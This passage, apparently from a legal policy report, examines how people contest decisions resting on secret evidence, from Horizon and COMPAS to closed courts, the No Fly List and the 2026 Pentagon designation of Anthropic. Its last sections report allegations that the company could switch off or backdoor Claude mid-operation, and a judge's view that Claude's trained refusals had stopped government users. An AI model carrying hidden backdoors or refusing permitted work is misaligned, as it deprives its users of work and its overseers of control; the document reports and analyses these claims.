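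In December 2019 the High Court in London found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including that of Seema Misra, who was pregnant when she went to prison in 2010. Her lawyers had repeatedly tried to get records of Horizon's faults before she was imprisoned. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

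A 1984 law required prosecutors to show that a computer was working properly before using its records. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, and courts returned to an older presumption that a machine works unless there is evidence that it doesn't. A defendant can rebut the presumption, but the prosecutor or the supplier usually holds the evidence she needs. The presumption was still in force in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing it.

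A proof of correct execution would not have protected people from Horizon's bugs. In 2015 a subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, pressed a key several times when her screen froze during an £8,000 cash transfer. Horizon recorded the transfer four times, so she appeared to be £24,000 short. The software had run as coded, so a proof of that calculation would have been valid, and might have made the presumption that the computer was working properly harder to rebut.

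Seals would have been more useful against remote tampering. If each branch had signed and sealed its transactions as they happened, any entry Fujitsu added later would have lacked the branch's signature. A subpostmaster could have pointed to that entry without knowing anything about the rest of the system.

### Challenging the rule itself

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing him, the judge received a report with his scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending by comparing an offender with data on similar people. All three scores were high. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to a total of six years in prison and five under supervision.

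Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, would not reveal how the tool weighed its factors. Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that this prevented him from challenging the tool's scientific validity. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court denied his request. The court reasoned that he and the judge had seen the same report, and that he could check its 21 questions and answers, including the answer that he had 12 previous arrests. It added that he could dispute the scores with other evidence.

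That last argument is weak because, although other evidence might show that Loomis was unlikely to reoffend, it would not reveal whether COMPAS had given an old arrest too much weight. His expert testified that the judge did not know whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

The court did restrict the use of COMPAS. A judge may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision. Any report containing them must also warn the judge:

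- that the company keeps its method secret;
- that nobody has tested the tool on Wisconsin's population;
- that some studies question whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk;
- that such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment.

From these warnings, a judge learns that a score may be wrong but not how wrong it is likely to be. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017 (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*).

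The outcome differed from Houston's partly because of how much the secret score counted. The sentencing judge said he would have given Loomis the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Wisconsin court accepted that other factors supported the decision. Houston's district also argued that the scores were just one factor, but its written policies showed otherwise. A judge's reasoning leaves much less of a record to check than written policies do.

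Since Loomis could already inspect the answers, a proof would have assured him that the sealed program turned them into those three scores. He would still have known nothing about the weights he wanted to challenge. A statistical study would have helped him more. Researchers can compare many scores with what the offenders later did, without anyone opening the code. New York had done such a study and found the tool satisfactory, but Wisconsin had not done one. Journalists at ProPublica used records of about 10,000 defendants in Florida and reported that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as higher risk far more often than white ones. Northpointe disputes their analysis. Outsiders can therefore gather evidence about whether a secret rule is adequate if they can see many individual results.

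Outsiders of this kind challenged SyRI, a Dutch system that linked records from tax, benefits and other agencies to pick out people to investigate for possible fraud. The government kept the risk model secret, saying that people who knew the indicators would adjust their behaviour. It did not notify people SyRI flagged. They could find out only by asking, so most had no reason to think there was anything to contest.

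A coalition of civil society groups and two writers, joined by a trade union, asked a court to stop SyRI altogether. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), The Hague District Court agreed that the law behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life. Such a law must strike a fair balance between its benefits and its intrusion into private life, but the court found SyRI "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The government had not given the judges enough information to check its description of the system. The court declared that the law had no binding effect. According to Privacy First, one of the claimants, the government did not appeal.

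The Wisconsin court rejected Loomis's challenge even though he could not find out how COMPAS worked, whereas the court in The Hague ruled against the Dutch government partly because it had not explained how SyRI worked. Much of the difference comes from the legal question, since European human rights law required the Dutch government to justify its intrusion into private life.

A government that wanted to revive such a system could use proofs to show that a sealed model used only the kinds of data the law allowed and applied the same rule to every address in a project. This would be better than relying on the government's word. But the judges had to weigh the intrusion against the benefit, and to do that they would also need to know what made someone look suspicious and how often the suspicion was right. Many projects targeted particular neighbourhoods, and a proof of equal treatment within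 a neighbourhood would not show why officials had chosen it.

### Who decides what stays secret in Europe?

Under European law, someone other than the company now assesses a disputed trade secret. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a contract worth about €10 a month to a customer known in court papers as CK, because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found CK's finances too weak. CK asked the agency for "meaningful information about the logic involved", which EU data protection law guarantees to people subject to such decisions.

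The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), in February 2025. It held that the agency must explain, in terms CK could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to CK's data. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough, but the agency could explain how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The Court also held that EU law does not permit a rule like Austria's, which normally blocked access whenever a trade secret was at risk.

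The company can therefore no longer settle the question by invoking secrecy, though CK may still have to rely on an official to notice errors in CK's file. The Court requires the agency to explain what it "actually" did, and a proof could show that the explanation fits the sealed model that produced the score.

The EU's AI Act adds a narrower right. Under Article 86, a person can ask for a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also be based on an AI system covered by the Act's list of high-risk uses, most of which qualify, including credit scoring and hiring. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying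 the rules that classify and govern the listed systems until as late as December 2027, which would make it unclear what the right covers in the meantime.

Article 86 gives people an explanation but no right to inspect the evidence behind it. Like American due process, it is of little use to an outsider who disputes a verdict about a product.

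## What have courts done when evidence had to stay secret?

For decades, courts have decided national security cases in which one side may not see the evidence. They sometimes make the government choose between disclosing the evidence and dropping its case. In other cases, a judge reads the evidence privately, often with help from a lawyer who may not discuss it with the person it concerns.

### Disclose the evidence or drop the charge

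American criminal law puts most of the burden of secrecy on the government. In the 1970s, defendants who knew state secrets could threaten to reveal them at trial, and prosecutors sometimes dropped the case. Congress responded with the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980.

Under the Act, the prosecutor first shows the judge any classified documents that the defence would normally receive. The judge may let the prosecutor black out passages or replace a document with a summary or with an admission of the facts it would tend to prove. The defence usually takes no part in this step. If the defendant wants to use classified information at trial, the judge holds a closed hearing on whether it is relevant. The government can again offer a substitute, but the judge may accept it only if it leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to defend himself.

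If the judge rejects the substitute, the Attorney General can still block disclosure. The judge must then normally dismiss the charges, or impose a lesser penalty such as deciding the disputed point against the government. In 1989 a judge dismissed the case against Joseph Fernandez, a former CIA station chief accused of lying about the Iran–Contra affair, because the Attorney General refused to release information that the judge thought Fernandez needed for his defence.

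Defence lawyers with security clearance can often read material that their client cannot. But prosecutors may not convict someone on evidence hidden from the defence. In *United States v. Abu Ali* (2008), a federal appeals court held that prosecutors had violated a defendant's rights by giving the jury complete documents that he had seen only in redacted form. The court upheld his conviction anyway because the other evidence was so strong.

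The first step is the weak point because a judge who compares a summary with the original has to imagine how the defence would use the original. A lawyer who has never seen the original cannot point out the detail that the summary omits.

The threat of dismissal works because the prosecutor chose to bring the case and can abandon it. But when someone sues the American government, a court may dismiss the lawsuit if it cannot go ahead without exposing state secrets, and the person who sued gets nothing.

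### Why Britain lets judges rely on secret evidence

British courts traditionally protected secrets by leaving them out of the case. Under the doctrine of public interest immunity, a minister certifies that releasing a document would harm the public, and if the judge agrees, neither side can use it. The government might then lose because its defence was in the excluded files, or a claimant might lose because the proof of wrongdoing was in them.

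In *Al Rawi v Security Service* (2011), former detainees at Guantanamo Bay and elsewhere alleged that British agencies had been complicit in their mistreatment. The government wanted the judge to read a defence that the detainees could not see. The UK Supreme Court held that courts could not do this in an ordinary claim for damages unless Parliament allowed it. Lord Kerr, one of the judges, warned that evidence "insulated from challenge may positively mislead".

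Parliament allowed closed material procedure in civil cases through the Justice and Security Act 2013. The Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022), by the retired High Court judge Sir Duncan Ouseley, reviews the Act's first five years and sets out the government's reasons for it. Ministers said that without the procedure they had to settle claims they might have defeated, that some of the money could reach terrorists, and that the public never learned whether serious allegations were true. They described the choice as "justice through a closed material procedure or no justice at all". A joint committee of the Commons and Lords was not convinced that courts faced a significant and growing number of civil cases they could decide only in this way.

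Secret evidence sometimes helps the government's opponents, which strengthens the government's argument. In 2019 the Campaign Against Arms Trade won a challenge in the Court of Appeal to the licensing of arms exports to Saudi Arabia. Courts normally presume that officials followed proper procedures, and Ouseley concluded that the campaigners could overcome this presumption only because the judges had seen the secret material. Under the old rules, that material would almost certainly have stayed out of the case.

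### How a closed material procedure works

The procedure under the 2013 Act has five main steps:

1. The government, or occasionally another party, asks the judge to declare that the case may use secret evidence. The Attorney General appoints a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who represents the interests of the person excluded from the secret part. In practice, that person almost always chooses the advocate.
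2. The advocate can talk freely to the person and their ordinary lawyers until she receives the secret material. After that they can still write to her, but she generally needs permission to send them anything beyond an acknowledgement, and the government can object to what she proposes to write.
3. The government gives the relevant material to the judge and the advocate, and identifies what it wants to withhold. The advocate argues for releasing more. The judge must let the government withhold anything that would damage national security if released, but must also consider ordering a gist, a summary that the person can safely see.
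4. If the judge refuses to let the government withhold something, the government can still keep it secret, but may not rely on it. If the material would have helped the other side, the judge can make the government drop a point or concede one.
5. The judge hears the case partly in public and partly in closed sessions, where the advocate can question witnesses. There is then an open judgment and, where necessary, a closed one that the excluded person cannot read.

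The fourth step resembles the American rule, although the government told Ouseley that it had never held back material after a judge refused permission. The main difference is in the fifth step, where a British judge in a civil case can decide against someone using evidence that person never sees.

### How much does the person have to know?

After the September 2001 attacks, Britain detained foreign terrorism suspects without charge, partly on secret evidence. In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights considered whether the detainees had been able to challenge their detention. The government had told one man that large sums had moved through his bank account, but kept secret the evidence linking the money to terrorism. He could explain where the money came from but could not answer the allegation that it was linked to terrorism. The Court found the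 procedure unfair to him and three others.

The Court did not require the government to disclose everything. If the government alleges that a man attended a training camp at a stated place between stated dates, he can offer an alibi without knowing who reported him. The Court accepted the procedure for detainees who had received such details, for example the dates and places of meetings with named suspects.

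Later that year, nine judges of the House of Lords applied the ruling to control orders, which imposed curfews and other restrictions on suspects. According to UKSC Blog's *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF and others*, they held that a suspect must know enough about the allegations to instruct his lawyers effectively, and that a hearing is unfair if he receives only general assertions and the case against him depends decisively on secret material. 5 Essex Chambers' *Schedule 7 Stop and Search* (2026) explains that the government must meet this minimum, usually called *AF (No 3)* after the case, even if disclosing the gist harms national security. The government can avoid that harm by giving up the restriction, and it revoked AF's control order rather than tell him more.

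One of the judges, Lord Hoffmann, followed the European ruling reluctantly. He thought a hearing could be fair without a gist if nothing the suspect might say would make a difference. Lord Phillips replied that judges often cannot be confident of this. The government needed only reasonable suspicion to impose a control order, and suspicion can rest on facts that have an innocent explanation known only to the suspect.

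Courts have not extended the right to a gist far beyond cases of this kind. In *Home Office v Tariq* (2011), an immigration officer lost his security clearance after police arrested two of his relatives in a terrorism investigation, and he sued for discrimination. Employment Cases Update's *Home Office v Tariq* reports that the UK Supreme Court allowed the use of secret evidence, with special advocates as a safeguard. The majority held that he had no absolute right to a gist.

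Two decisions in 2026 set similar limits. The January decision, *C3 v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (Jay 2026), concerned a British woman in a Syrian camp who was challenging the government's refusal of consular help. The judge held that her claim fell outside the European right to a fair trial, and therefore outside the right to a gist. In March, a judge refused to apply the *AF (No 3)* standard, or any intermediate level of disclosure, to the case of a solicitor whose work phone police had seized and searched under counter-terrorism powers (Tan 2026, *Policing Disclosure*).

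How much someone may learn about the evidence therefore depends heavily on what the government is doing to them. A person under a curfew must receive the substance of the allegations, but someone who sues over a search or a refusal of help may learn nothing about the decisive evidence if any summary would damage national security.

### What a special advocate cannot ask

Suppose an informant reports that a man met a bomb-maker in a café in Leeds on 3 May, when he was actually in hospital in Cardiff. The hospital's records would clear him, but he doesn't know that the date matters. The special advocate knows that it does, but not where the man was that day, so neither of them has a reason to look for the records.

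This is the strongest objection to closed procedures, and a skilled advocate can only partly overcome it. Before she sees the secret material, she can ask the claimant for a full account of his movements, but she has to guess what will be relevant. Afterwards she can look for contradictions in the files and question the informant's motives. Ouseley points out that contradictions and documents are often a better test of a witness than watching him speak. But he knew of only one case under the Act in which special advocates had called expert witnesses, and none in which an ordinary witness had given evidence for a claimant in a closed session.

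The secrecy can also discourage claimants from giving evidence in open court. A government lawyer might ask about something that the secret files appear to contradict, and the claimant would have no chance to explain the discrepancy. Ouseley notes that this risk also gives dishonest claimants a plausible excuse for staying silent.

When a dispute is about what officials did, the client's knowledge matters less. A claimant who says British agencies were complicit in his torture can describe what happened to him, but is unlikely to know what MI5 knew. The arms-export case was also about officials' reasoning.

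In the clearest example, special advocates won a case for people who didn't know about it. In February 2022 somebody at the Ministry of Defence accidentally shared a dataset containing the personal details of Afghans who had applied to move to Britain. The government kept the leak secret and set up a relocation scheme for some of those at risk, but excluded a judge and a journalist whose details had leaked. *CX1 and others v Secretary of State for Defence and another* (2025) describes a challenge to "a decision that the claimants do not know about". According to the Administrative Court Blog's *Divisional Court publishes CLOSED judgment in successful challenge* (2025), the special advocates won in April 2024, and the public version of the judgment appeared 16 months later.

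In the same case, special advocates for other Afghans later challenged the revised scheme on appeal. Doughty Street Chambers' *Secret Court of Appeal judgment addressing Afghan data leak opened* (2025) reports that neither the Afghans nor their ordinary lawyers knew that the appeals were taking place. A client who does not know about an appeal cannot correct an advocate who has misunderstood what he wants.

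### Who supports the special advocate?

Some of the first detainees to have special advocates refused to deal with them because the government's law officers had appointed the advocates. Letting people choose their advocates helped. In 2006 the government also created a support office to handle the advocates' secret papers. The office is part of the government's legal department but is supposed to work independently of the lawyers on the other side.

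That separation failed in January 2026. In *Al-Libi v Home Office & others*, Chamberlain (2026) examined what happened to Rachel Toney, a special advocate for a Guantanamo detainee who is suing over British agencies' alleged complicity in his torture. She still had secret files from an earlier, similar case, although she had twice asked officials to collect some of them. In December 2025, she used those files and her notes to persuade the judge that the government should search more widely for evidence.

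Lawyers for the Secret Intelligence Service, Britain's foreign intelligence agency, then pressed for the files' return. When they heard that Toney might ask the judge to let her keep them, they discussed reporting her to her vetting officer or professional regulator. On 20 January three officials, including one from the team representing the government in the case, went to her office while she was out, opened her safe, took the files and deleted a folder from her secure laptop.

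Chamberlain ruled that the officials had not acted unlawfully, because staff at the office had let them in. He also declined to find that the intelligence service had an improper motive. Nobody acting for the government had read the papers. But he found no basis for suspecting Toney of misconduct, and wrote that it would be "grossly unfair" if the government's side could even see an advocate's notes. The government returned the papers after a hearing in February and apologised.

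The judgment also requires special advocates in future to get permission from the court, or from whoever supplied the documents, before using secret documents from one case in another. An advocate who notices that the government has told two courts different things needs this permission before she can use the documents that prove it.

Special advocates had complained about their working conditions for years. In 2012, while Parliament was considering the Act, the government said it intended to keep summaries of closed judgments in a searchable database so that both sides could find earlier rulings. Ouseley found that the database had lapsed, leaving only a room of paper judgments in the judges' secure area. No special advocate, government lawyer or judge had used the room. In May 2024, Rozenberg (2024), in *Secret courts in crisis*, reported that 25 special advocates, including 16 senior barristers,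 were refusing new cases until the government provided proper support. McCullough (2024), in *Washed-up*, said he would return only if the government carried out Ouseley's recommendations.

### Do closed procedures reach the right result?

Ouseley concluded that the Act was meeting its aims and had helped both sides. His terms of reference excluded the question of whether closed procedures should exist. He had decided such cases as a judge, which gave him unusual knowledge of the system but perhaps also some sympathy for it.

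The figures are hard to interpret. Judges refused very few of the 54 applications to use the procedure in its first five years. All but one of the damages claims settled and none went to trial, although Parliament had passed the Act largely so that courts could decide such claims. Special advocates saw this as a failure. Ouseley replied that both sides could make better-informed settlements because the government and the advocates knew what secret evidence the judge would see.

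The claimant, however, does not know what the secret evidence shows. Cases tended to settle after the argument over disclosure had finished but before the government had released anything. Ouseley therefore recommended that special advocates be able to attend mediation. Ministers rejected the idea in the UK government's *Closed material procedure* (2024), saying that mediation deals with open matters and takes place in insecure rooms. A claimant may therefore have to accept or refuse an offer without advice from the special advocate, the only person on his side who has seen the evidence.

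The Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026) covers the year to June 2025. It records 13 applications and 16 declarations, some of them in response to earlier applications. No judge revoked a declaration that year or during the period Ouseley studied. The report lists 62 cases but identifies the winning side in only one. In that case, a court in Northern Ireland dismissed two people's claims for wrongful arrest more than nine years after the police first applied to use secret evidence.

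The public therefore cannot work out how often claimants win, let alone how often secret evidence leads a judge to the wrong decision. Publishing old closed judgments once they are harmless would help. Ouseley opposed this, partly because the losers might try to reopen their cases. But if a judgment contains a mistake that only the losing party could recognise, the case should be reopened.

### When the court cannot get the evidence either

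In British closed proceedings, the judge sees the secret material. European judges faced a harder problem in the case of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom a UN Security Council committee placed on its al-Qaida sanctions list in 2001. The EU froze his assets because the UN required it, and EU officials had little or none of the evidence against him.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2008 that the EU had violated Kadi's rights by freezing his assets without giving him reasons or a hearing. The EU then sent him a short UN summary of the allegations and kept his assets frozen. In 2013 the Court ruled for him again, holding that EU judges must check whether at least one of the reasons is specific enough and supported by evidence. Judges can read secret evidence that the person may not see, but if the authorities withhold it from the judges too, they must decide using only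 what the person has seen. Most of the allegations against Kadi were specific enough to answer, but the EU produced no evidence for them.

By then the UN had taken him off the list. In 2009 the Security Council had created the office of ombudsperson to review requests for removal. The ombudsperson collects information from governments, discusses the case with the person and then recommends keeping or removing the name. Since 2011 a recommendation to remove a name takes effect after 60 days unless every member of the sanctions committee opposes it or one of them refers it to the Security Council.

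The ombudsperson can question the person after reading the governments' information, as long as she doesn't reveal anything confidential. She could ask the man in the earlier example where he was in early May. This partly answers the objection to special advocates. But she is not a judge and cannot compel governments to share intelligence. Her role also covers only the sanctions list for al-Qaida and Islamic State.

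### Contesting a prediction

The American No Fly List raises a different difficulty, because the government puts people on it for what they might do. People on the list cannot fly to, from or within the United States, or through its airspace. To add someone, an official needs only a reasonable suspicion that the person poses a threat of terrorism.

Some of the errors are simple. The Congressional Research Service's *Terrorist Databases and the No Fly List* notes reports that airlines turned people away because their names resembled names on the list. In 2004 an FBI agent put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, on the list by misreading a form and ticking the wrong boxes. The government removed her from that list within months but left her on others, and fought her lawsuit for years, citing state secrets. The mistake came out only when the case went to trial in late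 2013. Ibrahim could not have guessed it from what she knew, but anyone who compared the form with the agent's intentions would have noticed it.

The US government used to answer complaints about the No Fly List with a letter that did not say whether the person was on it. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), thirteen American citizens and residents challenged this practice. Judge Anna Brown ruled that the government had to tell them whether they were on the list, give reasons and let them respond. To protect secret material, the government could provide unclassified summaries or show the material only to lawyers with clearance. A few months later, it told seven of the thirteen that they were not on the list.

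The ACLU's *Kashem, et al. v. Barr, et al* describes the revised process of April 2015. Citizens and permanent residents now learn whether they are on the No Fly List and may receive reasons, but have no right to see the evidence or to a hearing. Judge Brown upheld the new process, and plaintiffs who were still on the list appealed. In October 2019, in the same lawsuit, by then renamed *Kashem v. Barr*, Fisher (2019) ruled for a federal appeals court against the four men still in the case. None of them had ever faced criminal charges, and the ACLU (2019) said the government had kept each of them off planes for more than nine years. Fisher held that the listing criteria were clear enough for the conduct alleged and that the process was adequate under the three-part *Mathews* test. Judge Brown had read secret government filings privately, with no special advocate to argue against them.

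Even a complete file might not help someone contest a prediction. Suppose officials assess 100,000 travellers, ten of whom would attack an aircraft. A method that flags nine of the ten and 1% of the others would flag about 1,009 people, fewer than one in a hundred of them dangerous. An innocent man among them could admit every fact in his file and still be right that he is no threat. To show that the method is unreliable, he would need to know how often its predictions come true, but people who are barred from flying cannot show that they would have flown safely.

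The government can also try to end a dispute by taking the person off the No Fly List. Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, said that FBI agents had offered to take him off the list if he informed on his mosque in Portland, Oregon. He sued, and in 2016 the government removed him without explanation. It later promised not to relist him based on the information it then had, and argued that the case was over. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the promise did not rule out relisting him if he did the same things in future, such as attending a particular mosque. Two justices added that the government would not necessarily have to disclose classified information to end such a case.

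### A verdict that is secret by design

The Data Protection Review Court, which the United States created in 2022, withholds both the evidence and the verdict from the person who complained. It hears complaints from Europeans who think that American intelligence agencies collected their data unlawfully. The complainant does not have to show that anyone spied on her, which she could rarely do. An intelligence official investigates first, and the complainant can then ask for a review by three judges from outside the government. A special advocate argues for her interests, and the agencies must obey the court's decision.

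The complainant receives a standard reply. It neither confirms nor denies that the agencies had her data, and it states that the court either found no violation or ordered an appropriate remedy. She would get the same reply in either case, so it gives her no evidence of which happened. She would learn more from a zero-knowledge proof that no violation had occurred. The secrecy stops foreign spies from using complaints to find out whether the Americans are watching them, but it also leaves an innocent complainant unable to appeal against a finding she doesn't know about.

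Her protection therefore depends on the judges and on whoever supervises them. The order that set up the court invites an independent privacy board to review the complaints system every year. In January 2025 President Trump removed three of the board's members, leaving too few for it to act.

The review court's independence is now in dispute in Europe. The EU–US Data Privacy Framework of 2023 lets companies send personal data to the United States on the basis that American law protects it adequately, and the review court is a large part of that protection. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the European Commission's decision approving the framework. Delsol Avocats' *Appeal seeking annulment of the Data Privacy Framework dismissed* reports that he argued, among other things, that the review court was not independent of the American executive.

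The General Court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025. It pointed out that the Attorney General can remove the judges only for cause, and that neither he nor the agencies may interfere with their work. It also assessed the framework as it stood in 2023, before the changes to the privacy board.

EUR-Lex's *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (2025), the official notice, shows that Latombe has asked the Court of Justice to overturn the judgment and annul the decision. The appeal was pending when the notice appeared in December 2025. The Court of Justice struck down both earlier frameworks, and JD Supra's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* notes that it has tended to be more sceptical of American surveillance than the General Court. But a ruling that the review court lacks independence would not by itself entitle a complainant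 to learn what that court had found.

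## Which verdicts about AI companies already rest on hidden evidence?

In 2026, American officials and independent evaluators reached verdicts on several AI companies, but people who might have disputed those verdicts lacked part of the evidence. Either officials did not send or publish it, or a contract let the company being examined remove passages from a report. None of the verdicts relied on a zero-knowledge proof.

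### The verdict came before the reasons

The fullest public record comes from a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the department asked the company to make its models available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to let the models be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

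On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He also raised the opposite possibility, which was to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) give the dates of what followed:

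- 27 February: President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on social media and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. "This decision is final," he wrote.
- 2 March: Under Secretary Emil Michael dated a four-page memo setting out the reasons.
- 3 March: Hegseth signed the formal determinations.
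- 4 March: Anthropic received notice of the designation, without the memo. On the same day, Michael told the company by email that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.
- 9 March: Anthropic sued.
- 19 March: Anthropic received one of the two determinations, 20 days after the public announcement.

Hegseth made two determinations because he used two statutes, which give a company very different rights. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems. Lawfare notes that the supplier gets no notice or chance to reply, and cannot go to court if the government restricts who may see the decision.

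The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from a 2018 law on supply-chain security. It normally requires that a company get notice and a chance to respond before the exclusion. An agency head may postpone both if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, but must provide them as soon as practicable afterwards. A company has 60 days from the notice to ask the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, for review (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic therefore brought two cases, one in that court and one in a federal trial court in California.

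### What changed when the company saw the memo

Michael mainly argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought the Pentagon had crossed one of Anthropic's red lines. He wrote that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors.

Anthropic could answer this once it knew what the memo said. Its staff testified that once the company delivers a finished model, it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A model in use does not change by itself. To replace it, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government produced no evidence against any of this. By the summer, its lawyers had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with a model in use. They also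 conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" AI model.

Some of the memo's other claims became narrower when Michael had to explain them. He had written that Anthropic wanted an approval role in operational decisions. He later said this referred to a December 2025 meeting where the company's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them for permission to make an exception to a red line. The memo also complained that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of Claude during active operations. That complaint referred to a comment an unnamed executive had made to a software vendor. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

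The case is unusually good evidence of what disclosure can do, because the government's arguments from before and after the disclosure are both on record. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found that the risk assessment rested on "a core misunderstanding" of the technology, which Anthropic "could have readily dispelled". Withholding the memo does not seem to have protected any secrets. Lin saw no evidence that sensitive information had prevented the Pentagon from giving notice, and the government later filed its entire record on the court's public docket.

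A zero-knowledge proof would have been a poor substitute for the memo. Section 3252 requires a written determination that the exclusion is necessary and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available", and Hegseth signed one. If the Pentagon had sealed its file and proved that it contained the required statements and signature, the proof would have been valid. But Lin read the documents and found no discussion of any less intrusive measure. The law also requires the letters to congressional committees to discuss the alternatives, but Hegseth's six letters were identical and discussed none. Sealing the file would also have hidden the mistake about backdoors.

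A commitment would have been more useful, because the order of events mattered. The memo of 2 March came after the announcements of 27 February that it was supposed to justify. In court, the government also relied on a news article about an internal message in which Amodei criticised the Pentagon, but its own index dates the article to 4 March, the day after the formal determination. If officials had to publish a seal on their reasons before acting, a company receiving the file could immediately check which reasons came later.

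### Does the hearing have to come first?

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, misapplied § 3252, and denied it due process.

For the due-process claim, she first had to decide whether Anthropic had lost anything the Constitution protects, since the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers. American courts use the "stigma-plus" test, which requires that the government damaged someone's reputation and also took away a legal right or benefit. The leading example is a Wisconsin law that let officials post notices naming people as excessive drinkers and barred others from selling them alcohol. She found that Anthropic met the test because the government had officially labeled it a danger to national security and it had lost the right to compete for federal work.

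Lin then weighed the three *Mathews* factors. Anthropic expected to lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, and the misunderstanding about backdoors showed that the risk of error was serious. A real emergency could still have justified acting first. For example, the government may freeze a suspected terrorist group's money without warning, because the group would otherwise move it. But the Pentagon had not shown a comparable emergency. It was still negotiating with Anthropic on the day the notice arrived, and it required the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months.

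The government argued that Anthropic could contest the designation afterwards, by asking the Pentagon to reconsider or by going to court. It also said the company should have sent its technical evidence to the Pentagon instead of filing it with Lin. She replied that Anthropic had not known the basis for the designation until it sued.

Anthropic knew only that the Pentagon disliked its contract terms. Nobody had told the company that the Pentagon thought it could switch Claude off during a battle, so it had no reason to explain that it couldn't. The government's position still has some merit, because Anthropic had known about the disagreement for months and Hegseth had warned it of the designation three days beforehand.

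A later hearing also helps a company less if its customers have already reacted. Over 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the government's actions. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration. In response to Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic, law firms told military contractors that they might do best to reconsider their ties with the company. The government later conceded that the ban had no basis in statute. The contractors had no verdict of their own to appeal, and their trade associations could only file briefs supporting Anthropic.

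Anthropic asked the Pentagon to reconsider. MLex reports that the Pentagon refused in early June, and that Anthropic complained it should have learned of the refusal sooner. The request had gone to the same department that made the decision, and the department's head had already told the public that the decision was final.

### Two appeals panels, two results

The D.C. Circuit dealt with two Pentagon designations within six weeks. On 18 August it ruled in favour of Hesai, a Chinese technology company that the Pentagon had publicly listed among "Chinese military companies". Garcia (2026) wrote for the court that the listing triggered due process because it had reputational and legal consequences. Unless the government shows a particular need for urgency, it must notify the company in advance, disclose the unclassified material it plans to use, and accept a written rebuttal. Nine days later,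 Lin relied heavily on this decision and saw no principled way to distinguish Anthropic's § 3252 designation from Hesai's listing.

On 25 September, a different panel of the same court ruled two to one against Anthropic in the § 4713 case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Cir. 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had promptly notified the company of the exclusion and the reasons for it, and then given it a fair opportunity to contest them. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

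The explicit exception for urgent cases in § 4713 probably explains much of the difference from *Hesai*. The judges called the exception a novel and difficult question in April, when they refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes their reasoning that a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company mattered less than keeping courts from controlling how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

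Katsas and Lin also considered different risks. Katsas thought the Pentagon had "ample support" for its decision because Anthropic openly trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. Those restrictions had stopped government users more than once, and a dispute about an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would do what it needed. This argument does not depend on a secret backdoor, so Anthropic's answer to Michael's memo does not rebut it.

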